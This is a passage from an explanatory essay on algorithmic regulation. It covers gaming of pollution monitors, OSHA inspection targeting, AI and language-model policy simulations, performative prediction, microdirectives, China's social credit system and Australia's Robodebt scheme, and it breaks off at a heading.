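Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, reached a more favourable result, finding that real-time monitors in China led officials to penalise more local polluters, choose their targets better and reduce pollution overall. Yang and colleagues also estimated a citywide reduction, though it was not statistically significant, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Automation probably reduced pollution somewhat, but readings taken near the monitors would overstate the improvement for the whole city.

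### Three faults with different remedies

A false reading, a true reading from an unrepresentative place and a measurement of the wrong thing need different remedies, though people often call all three "gaming".

Automation makes it harder to type in a false reading, one that doesn't match the air at the instrument, but people can still tamper with the equipment. In Xi'an, China, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, then put it back when pollution rose.

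In 2016 the central government put six private companies in charge of the stations, which city governments had run until then. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then became much more likely to give other contracts to the company running their monitors. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 percent, depending on the measure, while satellite readings showed no significant change. Penalties for air pollution also became rarer for factories near the stations, relative to those farther away. Fisman and colleagues infer from this pattern that cities were trading contracts for favourable readings. They have no direct evidence of tampering, and satellite estimates are less precise than ground monitors. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why only the ground readings would improve after a contract.

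Regulators can catch false readings with an independent check, such as a second instrument outside the first operator's control. They also need a rule for missing data, since an official can avoid a bad reading by switching the monitor off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests whether local governments in the United States skip monitoring when their own public alerts predict bad air. In the first Surat trial, plants that sent too little data received the same escalating warnings as plants that polluted too much.

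When people influence a sensor's readings without touching it, as the mayor in the example above did, an audit of the instrument may find nothing wrong. Spraying water beside a station, a common tactic in China, is a borderline case because it does clean the air, but only near the sensor. The remedy is to measure in more places, or at times and places that people can't predict. Yang and colleagues recommend adding satellites, mobile monitors and reports from the public.

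The third fault can occur even when everyone is honest. CARB's *California Satellite Methane Project* says that instruments like the ones California uses detect emissions from "large, discrete sources". They can therefore miss thousands of small leaks that add up to a large total. MethaneSAT, an Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) satellite project, found high total emissions in the San Joaquin basin. EDF, which campaigns for stricter methane rules, blames an exemption that California granted in 2018 and that covers more than 27,000 heavy oil wells. It traces the exemption to emissions figures that the industry reported in 1993 and 1995. Even if CARB got every visible plume fixed, emissions from these wells could continue, and more frequent scans with the same kind of instrument wouldn't help much. The state would need to measure total emissions or send inspectors to the exempt wells.

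### Using data for new purposes

A satellite that measures gas over a landfill reveals little about anyone's private life, but sensors that follow people can reveal much more, depending on what the system records and how long it keeps the data. In Beyond Transparency, O'Reilly points out that tracking drivers' speed also means tracking their location. But a system can enforce the speed limit without storing the location of anyone who obeys it, and it can anonymise the data it uses to manage traffic.

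O'Reilly illustrated the data reuse he feared with data that the US National Security Agency had collected to fight terrorism overseas. Other agencies asked for this data to pursue domestic crime, including copyright infringement.

O'Reilly proposed limiting the reuse of data as a safeguard, but such a limit failed in Singapore. In 2020 the government told residents that it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing system, only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under their general powers to investigate crime, and had already done so in a murder investigation. After public criticism, Parliament passed a law that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime. When the government made its original promise, no law exempted the data from the police's existing powers. The technical limits were more dependable.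 Phones and tokens stored contact records locally and deleted them after 25 days, so the police could not obtain older records that nobody had uploaded.

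## Predicting violations and the effects of new rules

A regulator can use a model to predict where people will break an existing rule, or what a new rule would do. A workplace safety agency, for example, might want to know which warehouses will have the most injuries next year, or how many injuries a new limit on working in extreme heat would prevent. Old inspection and injury records are a reasonable guide to which warehouses will have the most injuries, because the rule and most of the workplaces will stay the same. They are a much weaker guide to the effect of the heat limit, because nobody has worked under it yet.

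### Choosing where to inspect

OSHA can inspect only a small share of the worksites it covers, so choosing them better could prevent injuries at little extra cost. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies an OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces and randomly chose some of them to inspect.

Ordinary inspection records are misleading because inspectors usually go where conditions are already bad, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than others even if the inspections help. This programme chose workplaces at random, so those not chosen show roughly what would have happened without a visit. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent, which implies that a typical workplace on the list would have had about 27 in that time without an inspection.

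Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. They compared targeting the workplaces where OSHA expects the most injuries with targeting those where it expects an inspection to prevent the most. The two methods can select different workplaces, because a foundry with 40 expected injuries might have already fixed everything an inspector would notice, while a visit to a nursing home with 20 expected injuries might prevent four of them.

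OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where it expected inspections to prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have done nearly as well. Other agencies can adopt this second method more easily, because they can predict injuries from ordinary records, whereas predicting what an inspection will prevent usually takes data from randomised inspections.

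### Why a gain on past data is not yet a gain in the field

OSHA never used the models to choose which workplaces to inspect, so the estimate relies on the agency's earlier random selections. Suppose a model prioritises nursing homes with rising injury rates. By chance, OSHA inspected some of those homes and not others, so the difference in their later injuries suggests what inspecting all of them would have achieved. This is a good method, but it assumes that everything apart from the list of workplaces to inspect would have stayed the same.

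Employers might change their behavior if a new model chose which workplaces to inspect. Injury rates come largely from employers' own reports, and the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes how targeting by injury rate alone already sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while missing firms that report inaccurately or expose workers to dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. If employers learned that the new model relied on reported injuries, they would have more reason to underreport them, as Goodhart's law predicts. Employers who worked out that the model would never pick them could also take less care to comply.

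Chance also distorts estimates of which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. If a hundred workplaces would all benefit equally, their estimates would still vary, and the ten highest would look like unusually good targets. Researchers can reduce this error by fitting the model on some workplaces and testing it on others, but they can't use this method to learn about workplaces outside the programme, which were generally less dangerous to begin with.

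In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson and colleagues urged OSHA to use machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. OSHA could test this directly by giving the model's list to a randomly chosen half of its local offices and comparing injuries across both halves' territories a few years later. It should also keep inspecting some workplaces at random. Otherwise it would collect new data only on workplaces the model flags, and could not discover dangerous ones the model misses.

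### The AI Economist

Predicting the effect of a new rule requires some account of how people will respond to it. Economists have traditionally written that account as equations. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, instead let simulated workers discover their own responses to a tax by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Their system is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the logic of policy simulation clearly:

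1. Simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. They differ in skill, which determines how much a house earns them.
2. Each worker tries to maximise a score, u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L. Here C is the worker's coins, L is the labour done so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value to someone who already has many.
3. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year and divides the revenue equally among the workers.
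4. Early in training, the workers face largely random tax rates, so they learn how to respond to many different schedules.
5. The planner then starts learning as well. It tries new rates, the workers adapt, and it keeps moving towards rates that raise its own score, a measure of social welfare that the researchers choose.

Zheng and colleagues compared the result with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax rate at income z:

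τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + αe)

G is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people earning more than z, relative to the average person. α describes how incomes are spread around z. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by one percent. In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner's tax rates were almost the same as the formula's.

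In the richer economy, it did better than the formula. With four workers, average welfare (weighted towards the poor) was 8 percent higher than under Saez's rates, and the product of equality and productivity was 12 percent higher. With ten workers the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. One reason is that the formula treats each worker's response as independent. In the simulation, a higher tax on the most skilled builder also hurt the poorest workers, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them. The workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next.

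An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), included a test in which the researchers paid people recruited online to play the game in groups of four, with bonuses that depended on their scores. The learned tax was comparable to Saez's on equality and productivity combined. It beat all three alternatives, including a version of the US federal schedule, on welfare weighted towards the poor. But the researchers had to remove trading because they could not build a usable interface for it. They also had to cut the income brackets to a third of their original size because people produced less than the simulated workers. Participants blocked each other from reaching resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

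The tax still worked when people played a five-minute game, a test most simulated policies have not passed, but this is very little evidence of how it would work in a national economy. The researchers did not endorse the schedule for real use, and gave a similar warning in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people having no responses beyond those the simulation allows. The simulated workers could not, for example, emigrate or take undeclared cash payments.

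### Language models as simulated citizens

Newer simulations replace these blank learners with language models that play particular people. A language model has already learned from a great deal of text about how people behave, so developers don't have to write rules of behaviour or train each worker from scratch. AgentSociety, described in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), has more than 10,000 agents, and its developers have used it to study universal basic income.

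In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the tax experiment this way. They gave a small language model up to a hundred different roles, with skills drawn from US census data on incomes. Each simulated worker chose how many hours to work, while another copy of the model, the planner, proposed tax rates and received feedback on how welfare changed. The planner's tax rates produced welfare similar to or higher than that under Saez's formula.

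Karten and colleagues fitted the distribution of skills to the census, so the close match between the two is no evidence that the simulated workers respond to taxes as Americans would. Some of the responses also come from the instructions. For example, one worker's prompt describes an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes feel like "a punishment for success". The comparison with Saez's formula used only simulated workers, so it shows that the planner sets taxes well for language models, but not that it would do so for people.

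In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) of the consultancy PwC checked their simulation against real behaviour. They had a language model play ten residents of the United Arab Emirates and estimate how likely each was to go to work, shop or stay at home under different Covid-19 restrictions. They adjusted the answers to fit phone location data from the first year of the pandemic, then predicted movements on ten later dates. The average error was 20.7 percent lower than that of a standard statistical model.

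The simulation was more accurate than the statistical model for workplaces, parks and shops, but less accurate for groceries, public transport and time at home. Its lower average error came from workplaces, where the statistical model's error was 70 percentage points and the simulation's was 8. Across the other five categories, the simulation's average error was 29 points, compared with 25 for the statistical model. With so few simulated people and dates, a larger test could reverse the overall result.

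Other researchers have checked simulated people against surveys. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's AI strategy, cites a study that built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This result is impressive, but it concerns opinions that people already hold. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) summarises work in which simulated answers matched broad averages but varied too little. That would be a serious fault in a policy model, because a new rule often does the most harm to people in unusual circumstances.

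### Can the models predict effects?

The most relevant test for policy is whether a model can predict how much an intervention changes behaviour. In a study in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The economist Steve Bickley explains that the model was often good at ranking treatments by effectiveness, but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Averaging its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, similarly found that simulated subjects got the direction of effects right in three foreign-policy experiments, though they could misjudge the size. They recommend using simulations to decide which treatments to test on people.

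Predicting what people do is a harder test. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) simulated two trials that had tried to raise Covid-19 vaccination, in Sweden and rural Ghana, and checked the predictions against official vaccination records. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held back for testing. Four models trained on similar trials and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

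Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants helped them predict vaccination rates, but their predictions mostly reproduced the results of that small sample, including its chance variation. The payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the sample, and the models trained only on that sample predicted 1.6 to 2.8. Across the five Swedish treatments, these models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for predicting that no treatment would have any effect.

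A model can therefore simulate people realistically without accurately predicting how a policy would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that when researchers chose the instructions that made simulated answers look most like those of real people who had received no treatment, the predicted effects of the treatments became less accurate. A government that has not yet tried its policy has the same limitation, because it can only compare simulated answers with those of people the policy has not affected.

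Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and small open models, which are much weaker than today's best, and results with newer models are considerably better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans for economics studies and asked them to predict the results directly, without simulating people. She used only studies whose findings came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is small by social science standards. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate, with about 80 percent of results falling within the ranges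 meant to contain 80 percent of them.

These findings are compatible, because a model can be accurate across many studies and still be wrong about one payment in one country. A few outlying papers accounted for much of the error in Vivalt's sample. All but two of her studies were randomised trials; the exceptions covered school phone bans and restrictions on using food aid to buy sugary drinks. A trial changes conditions for some people while the economy around them stays roughly the same, whereas a law changes them for everyone, and prices, wages and habits may then change too. Current models are probably a good way to choose between ideas before a trial, and better than an official's hunch when no trial is possible. There is much less evidence on how well they predict the effects of a whole law.

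### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a problem with using past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. That behaviour was partly a response to the old policy, so if the policy changes, people will change their behaviour, and the patterns in the old data may disappear.

For example, suppose a tax agency finds that people who claim a home office deduction almost never cheat, so it stops auditing them to save money. If they were honest because the agency audited them so often, cheating will rise once they notice the change. The agency will have made a bad decision based on an accurate statistic, and more data from the years of frequent audits would not have helped.

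The usual response to Lucas is to model things that should stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what they can do, and to work out their behaviour from those. Zheng and colleagues write that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt to each new tax. This is fair within the simulation, but in a real country people's responses depend on preferences and options that the researchers have to guess. If they choose the wrong value for η, the simulated workers will still adapt, but in ways that real workers would not.

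The tax rate from Saez's formula depends heavily on the elasticity used. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the simulated workers' past behaviour, but using a value of about 3 in the formula gave the best welfare, largely because workers affected each other's incomes. If 1 − G is 0.8 and α is 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 31 percent with an elasticity of 0.87 and 12 percent with an elasticity of 3.

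Language models bring back the problem in its original form because they learn from text that people wrote under past policies. Their training text may include how drivers responded to earlier fuel taxes, and they may even reason well about a new one, but nobody can tell from a simulated driver's fluent explanation which of the old patterns will hold under the new tax.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

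Lucas was concerned with policies, but a prediction can also change behaviour once people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data will look the same whichever model someone uses. They instead let the data depend on the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using the model with those settings. z is one case from that distribution, such as a firm and whether it broke a rule. ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, meaning how wrong the model is about that case, and E is the average over all cases. PR(θ), the "performative risk", is therefore the model's average error in the world that it has helped to create.

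The obvious way to keep up with a changing world is to retrain. The agency uses a model, collects new data, fits the model that would have been best for those data, and repeats. If retraining eventually gives back the same model, the process has reached a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it will reach a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly the world reacts, as the largest shift in the data for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error must grow as the model moves away from its best setting. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Retraining settles down, in other words, if people don't react too strongly to the model.

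In an invented example, an agency publishes a prediction, θ, of the share of small care homes that will break safety rules. If the prediction is high, insurers charge the homes more, the homes have less money for staff, and more of them break the rules. Suppose the actual share is p = 0.1 + 0.8θ, and the agency uses the loss (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a home that breaks the rules and 0 for one that doesn't. For this loss, γ and β both equal 2, so γ/β = 1. The reaction ε is 0.8, which is below 1, so the condition holds.

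The agency starts by predicting 20 percent. The actual share turns out to be 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 26 percent, so it predicts 26 percent the next year. That produces 30.8 percent, then 34.6 percent, and so on up to 50 percent, where the prediction finally matches the result. The average error at each point is p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ²:

| Prediction (θ) | Homes that break the rules (p) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
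| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% (stable) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable point has the largest error of any possible prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that this can happen in general, even when retraining reliably converges. An agency official would have trouble noticing, because the prediction of 50 percent is exactly right every year.

The table also shows why accuracy is a poor goal for a regulator. Predicting 0 percent and predicting 100 percent give the same error, but predicting 100 percent leaves nine times as many homes breaking the rules. The performative risk measures only how well the model predicts, so the regulator has to add the harm to residents separately.

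Predicting more violations can also reduce them. Suppose inspectors visit places in proportion to the predicted share of violations, θ, and the actual share is p = 0.8 − θ. A prediction of 60 percent brings so many inspectors that only 20 percent of firms break the rules. The retrained model then predicts 20 percent, inspections fall, and violations return to 60 percent. Here ε is 1, which is not less than γ/β, and the cycle never ends. The same kind of overcorrection made the car dealer's stock swing in Meadows's simulation.

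Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best models can differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. The two models are therefore close when reactions are weak, meaning ε is small. In the care home example the limit is 1.6, which is no help because predictions between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that finding the best model is usually much harder than finding a stable one, because it requires knowing how the world would react to models nobody has used. If an agency knew D(θ) well enough to simulate it, it could search for the best model on a computer. A policy simulation is meant to supply that knowledge, so its value depends on whether it predicts the reactions correctly. The theory also assumes that the same model always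 produces the same reaction, which few governments could rely on because real firms learn from experience and hire people to help them.

### How to test a policy model

Matching past data is weak evidence that a model can predict reactions to something new. A better test is to publish its forecasts before a rule takes effect. Each forecast should include the outcome, the date and a range. For example, an agency might predict that a heat rule will reduce hospital visits for heat illness by 12 percent within two years, with an 80 percent chance that the reduction is between 4 and 20 percent. One correct forecast could be luck, but if the agency made twenty and about sixteen of the outcomes fell within the predicted ranges, officials would have good reason to trust the ranges. They should also check whether the model did better than a prediction of no effect, since the models in the Swedish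 vaccination study did not.

Even a correct forecast doesn't show that the rule caused the change. Hospital visits might have fallen because of a mild summer. To test whether the rule was responsible, an agency can introduce it district by district in random order and compare the districts that have it with those still waiting. The pollution market in Surat was a test of this kind, because the plants that joined it were chosen at random.

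The groups need to be large. In Ghana, whole villages received the same treatment, and chance differences between villages could have produced a typical error of up to 14 percentage points in the measured effects, which is too large to tell a good model from a useless one. Introducing a rule in stages also works badly when its effects cross borders. If one district raises a tax and businesses move next door, comparing the two districts will exaggerate the damage, because the district without the increase has gained those businesses.

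A short trial can miss how firms will eventually react to a rule. Some may not adapt if they expect the rule to end with the trial, and others will need several years to find the loopholes, just as the simulated workers had to learn to shift their income between tax years. Agencies should therefore leave some districts without the rule long enough to see the later reactions, although this means delaying a rule that may well be working.

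## Decisions and sanctions applied by software

A system that has detected or predicted a violation may apply the decision or sanction itself, without an official reviewing the case. Yeung distinguishes this automatic execution from a recommendation, but officials sometimes follow recommendations so routinely that the difference is small.

### From advice to a locked ignition

Interventions differ in how much choice they leave. This table lists them from the weakest to the strongest:

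| Form | Example | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A route planner recommends a quieter road | Ignore it at no cost |
| Personalised nudge | A travel app lists the bus first for a commuter who tends to pick the top option | Choose something else, after noticing the alternatives |
| Score with consequences | A ride-hailing company suspends drivers whose ratings fall too low | Accept a lower score and the risk that comes with it |
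| Charge or fine | Software sends a ticket to a driver whom a camera caught speeding | Pay, or contest it |
| Refusal or block | An alcohol interlock stops a car from starting after a failed breath test | Nothing, until someone lifts the block |

The more forcefully software enforces a rule, the more its mistakes matter. A wrongly fined driver can contest the fine later, while a sober driver whose ignition interlock misreads a breath test can't start the car. Fines also leave room for justified disobedience, which a car that can't exceed the speed limit does not. Under a system of fines, someone can speed to get an injured child to hospital and explain this to a court afterwards.

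Modest penalties can work well if they arrive reliably. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars using several years of speed camera records. After a driver received a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and the rate of re-offending by 70 percent. Higher fines had little additional effect. These findings favour automating enforcement for offences like speeding, where an instrument can establish the facts and software can send every ticket promptly.

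Many rules are written with the expectation that they will not be fully enforced. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of a Maryland highway with a limit of 55 miles per hour, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. Software that fined every driver above 55 would enforce a limit that hardly anyone had meant literally, so legislators would have to decide what speed limit they want before automating enforcement.

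They would also have to decide what counts as a violation. Robohub's *We Robot conference 2 law as algorithm* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same driving data. Even with exact speeds and limits, the programmers had to interpret the rule. If a driver goes over the limit for ten minutes, dips below it for two seconds and speeds up again, one programmer might count one offence and another two. The programmer makes that choice once for every driver, instead of case by case as a police officer does.

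### Nudges that adapt to each person

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. The best-known example is the retirement plan that enrols workers automatically and lets them opt out. Most people stick with the default, so they save more.

Yeung calls algorithmic nudges "hypernudges". An ordinary default is the same for everyone and changes only when someone revises the policy. Danaher (2017) explains in *Algocracy as Hypernudging* that a hypernudge draws on patterns that people could not find unaided, and that software keeps adjusting it to each person in real time. A tax agency could, for example, learn that one taxpayer responds to warnings and another to praise, and write to each accordingly.

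Critics of nudging object that its designers may not be trying to serve people's interests, and that many nudges work best when nobody notices them. Its defenders, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, reply that no way of presenting a choice is neutral, and that people can always refuse. The first reply applies equally to hypernudges, since a travel app has to list something first. The second is weaker for hypernudges, because a person who sees a unique version of a choice may never learn that other people saw a different one, whereas workers who share a default can discuss it and complain. An agency that uses hypernudges should at least publish its aim and keep a record of what it showed each person.

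### Microdirectives

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a limit of 55 miles per hour, specifies exactly what drivers must do, but it is the same for an expert on an empty road and a novice in fog. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", allows for these differences, but drivers may not learn what it required until a judge decides. Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with such a standard. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the state's supreme court struck down the standard because it gave drivers too little notice of what the law required.

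Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), predicted that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Legislators would state a general goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of commands covering every situation, then send each person the relevant command when they needed it. Such a command, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective, would be as clear as a rule and would fit the circumstances as closely as a standard. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (Eliot, 2020) quotes an example from them in which one driver's speed limit is 51.2 miles per hour.

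Smart traffic lights are an early example of decisions applied by software. They account for traffic, weather and time of day in ways no driver could follow, but drivers only have to understand red and green.

A goal as broad as "safe roads" would not be enough. Casey and Niblett, in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* (2019), point out that an algorithm told only to minimise accidents would set every speed limit at zero. Legislators would have to give specific weights to safety, travel time, pollution and fuel. In a simplified, invented version, the software minimises the cost of each mile driven:

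cost = T/v + kv²

Here v is the speed, T is the value of an hour of travel time, and kv² is the expected cost of accidents. The total cost is lowest when v³ = T/(2k). Suppose this gives a limit of 60 miles per hour on a dry road. If rain doubles the risk of accidents, k doubles and the limit falls to about 48. But k also includes the value that the legislature puts on an injury, so doubling that value also lowers the limit on a dry road to about 48. A driver who sees 48 on the dashboard can't tell from that number whether the weather or a political decision lowered the limit.

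Casey and Niblett suggest avoiding disagreements about the goal by training software on past judgments to predict what judges would decide. This would make the law more consistent, but it would also copy any bias that judges share. If software replaced the judges, there would be few new cases to learn from, and the law would stop developing. The approach would also work badly for disputes that rarely reach court. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a system that turns past cases into a growing store of "micro-directives", which it uses to predict judgments rather than to tell citizens what to do.

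### A crash at dusk

Speed limits are an easy test of the idea because instruments can record most of what matters. Suppose instead that a driver obeying a personalised limit of 28 miles per hour hits a cyclist at dusk. The cyclist says the driver was looking at a phone, and the driver says the bicycle had no lights. A court has to decide whether each took reasonable care.

The car's records can establish its speed, but they may not resolve the disputes about the phone and the lights, and what was reasonable depends on both. If the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, a microdirective could have told the driver to brake. If they didn't, the command to drive at 28 was computed for an empty road. Obeying that command is evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence.

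Predicting the judgment wouldn't resolve the dispute either. Casey and Niblett ask what an algorithm should do if it finds that 60 percent of judges would hold a defendant liable. Declaring the defendant liable turns a 60 percent risk of liability into a certainty, while awarding 60 percent of the damages would dramatically change legal doctrine. The question also assumes that the judges agree on the facts. In the cyclist's case, someone still has to hear the witnesses and decide whom to believe.

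The claim that microdirectives combine certainty with flexibility therefore holds best where people agree on the goal, sensors can capture the relevant facts in time, and the command is simple. Casey and Niblett accept much of this. They expect conventional law to survive in areas such as criminal sentencing, where people disagree about the purpose of punishment, and say that in some cases, but not all, software could give a person a personalised command before they act.

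Even where microdirectives work, they provide a narrower kind of certainty than a rule does. A driver can plan tomorrow's journey around a known limit of 55, but has to wait and see what a personalised limit will be. Endicott and Yeung (2021) think some personalisation is worth having, but that unrestrained personalisation by computer is incompatible with the rule of law because it fails to respect the agency of individuals and of the state itself. The traffic example suggests why, since people who receive only commands have no general rule to reason from or argue about, and officials who only pass the commands on have made no judgment that they could defend.

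### Ratings and scores

Scores affect behaviour by attaching benefits or penalties to a running record of what a person has done. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) describes this as a feedback loop. Software observes people's actions, computes how well they match a goal, and changes their scores. People then adjust their behaviour to improve their scores.

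Uber combines passengers' ratings with records of how often drivers accept or cancel trips, and it can suspend drivers with poor ratings. Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht used Uber drivers as a case study for a framework that divides algorithmic regulation into representation, direction and intervention. Roughly, these terms refer to how a system describes people in data, what it steers them towards, and how it acts on them.

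The framework helps separate complaints that a driver might lump together as "the algorithm is unfair". If a passenger gives two stars because of a traffic jam, the fault is in the representation, and the company could fix it by discounting ratings from delayed trips. If drivers lose money by accepting distant pickups, the measurements may be accurate, and the dispute is about direction. A driver who loses a week's income before anyone hears an explanation has a complaint about the intervention.

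O'Reilly thought that ratings could regulate taxis better than any amount of government regulation, because they would eliminate drivers who gave poor service. This is plausible for politeness and punctuality, which passengers can judge. But passengers can't easily detect worn brakes or missing insurance, so a driver with a five-star rating may still be dangerous.

Scores can also change behaviour in ways their designers did not plan, which sociologists call reactivity. After publishers began ranking universities, some universities changed how they selected students and spent money, and hired "ranking managers". American credit scores began as a way for lenders to judge the risk of a loan, but consumers have learned to manage their payment history and the share of available credit they use, because these account for 35 and 30 percent of the usual formula.

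Cristianini and Scantamburlo conclude that credit scores regulate consumers whatever their designers intended, and quote Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does". This is a useful warning for anyone evaluating a score, but it stretches the meaning of "regulation". Ulbricht and Yeung's definition requires intent, although lenders who use credit scores to manage risk would meet that requirement.

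### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a loose collection of government records, blacklists and local programmes, many of them aimed at companies. The government does not give every citizen a single national score that it adjusts after each good or bad act, though people outside China often imagine that it does.

The blacklists have the most force. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) report that people and companies can be blacklisted for acts including tax evasion and refusal to carry out legal duties. Those listed can face limits on high-speed train travel, hotels, purchases and access to government programmes. In some cases authorities also give people points for their behaviour. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call the lists and points together a "national scoring system", though the term fits the points better than the lists.

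A debtor banned from buying tickets because of an unpaid court debt can know which act led to the ban, which is much harder with a score that combines dozens of signals. There are still good reasons to object to the ban. A train journey has little to do with an unpaid debt, and if a name is on the ban list by mistake, every booking system that relies on the list will repeat the error.

### Robodebt

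Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how it happened.

The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years and treated discrepancies as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for details. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the inquiry's overview, explains that the new scheme aimed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff work as possible. The government expected it to provide most of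 the A$1.7 billion that a package of welfare measures was supposed to save over five years.

The software worked as follows:

1. It took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the whole year.
2. It compared this with the income that the person had reported to the department while receiving benefits.
3. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
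4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided the income evenly across the fortnights in the period.
5. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit that the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back.

The averaging step conflicted with the Social Security Act 1991, which bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. The Act works this way so that people get help when they have little or no income, even if they earned well at another time of year.

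#### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose Maya earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the second half. She correctly reports having no income while on the benefit. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
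|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged wages | Not claimed | $175 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $425 |

Maya's wages for the year are $26,000, so the software assigns her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. At that income her benefit would fall by half of $850, or $425. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe $5,525, and the scheme could automatically add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to $6,077.50. Her employer's figure and her own reports are both correct, and she owes nothing. The debt appears only because the software spread her wages over months when she had none.

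If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the wages over the first half of the year and found no overpayment. But employers only had to give the financial year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to be affected, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide and many students work irregular hours.

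#### The burden of proof

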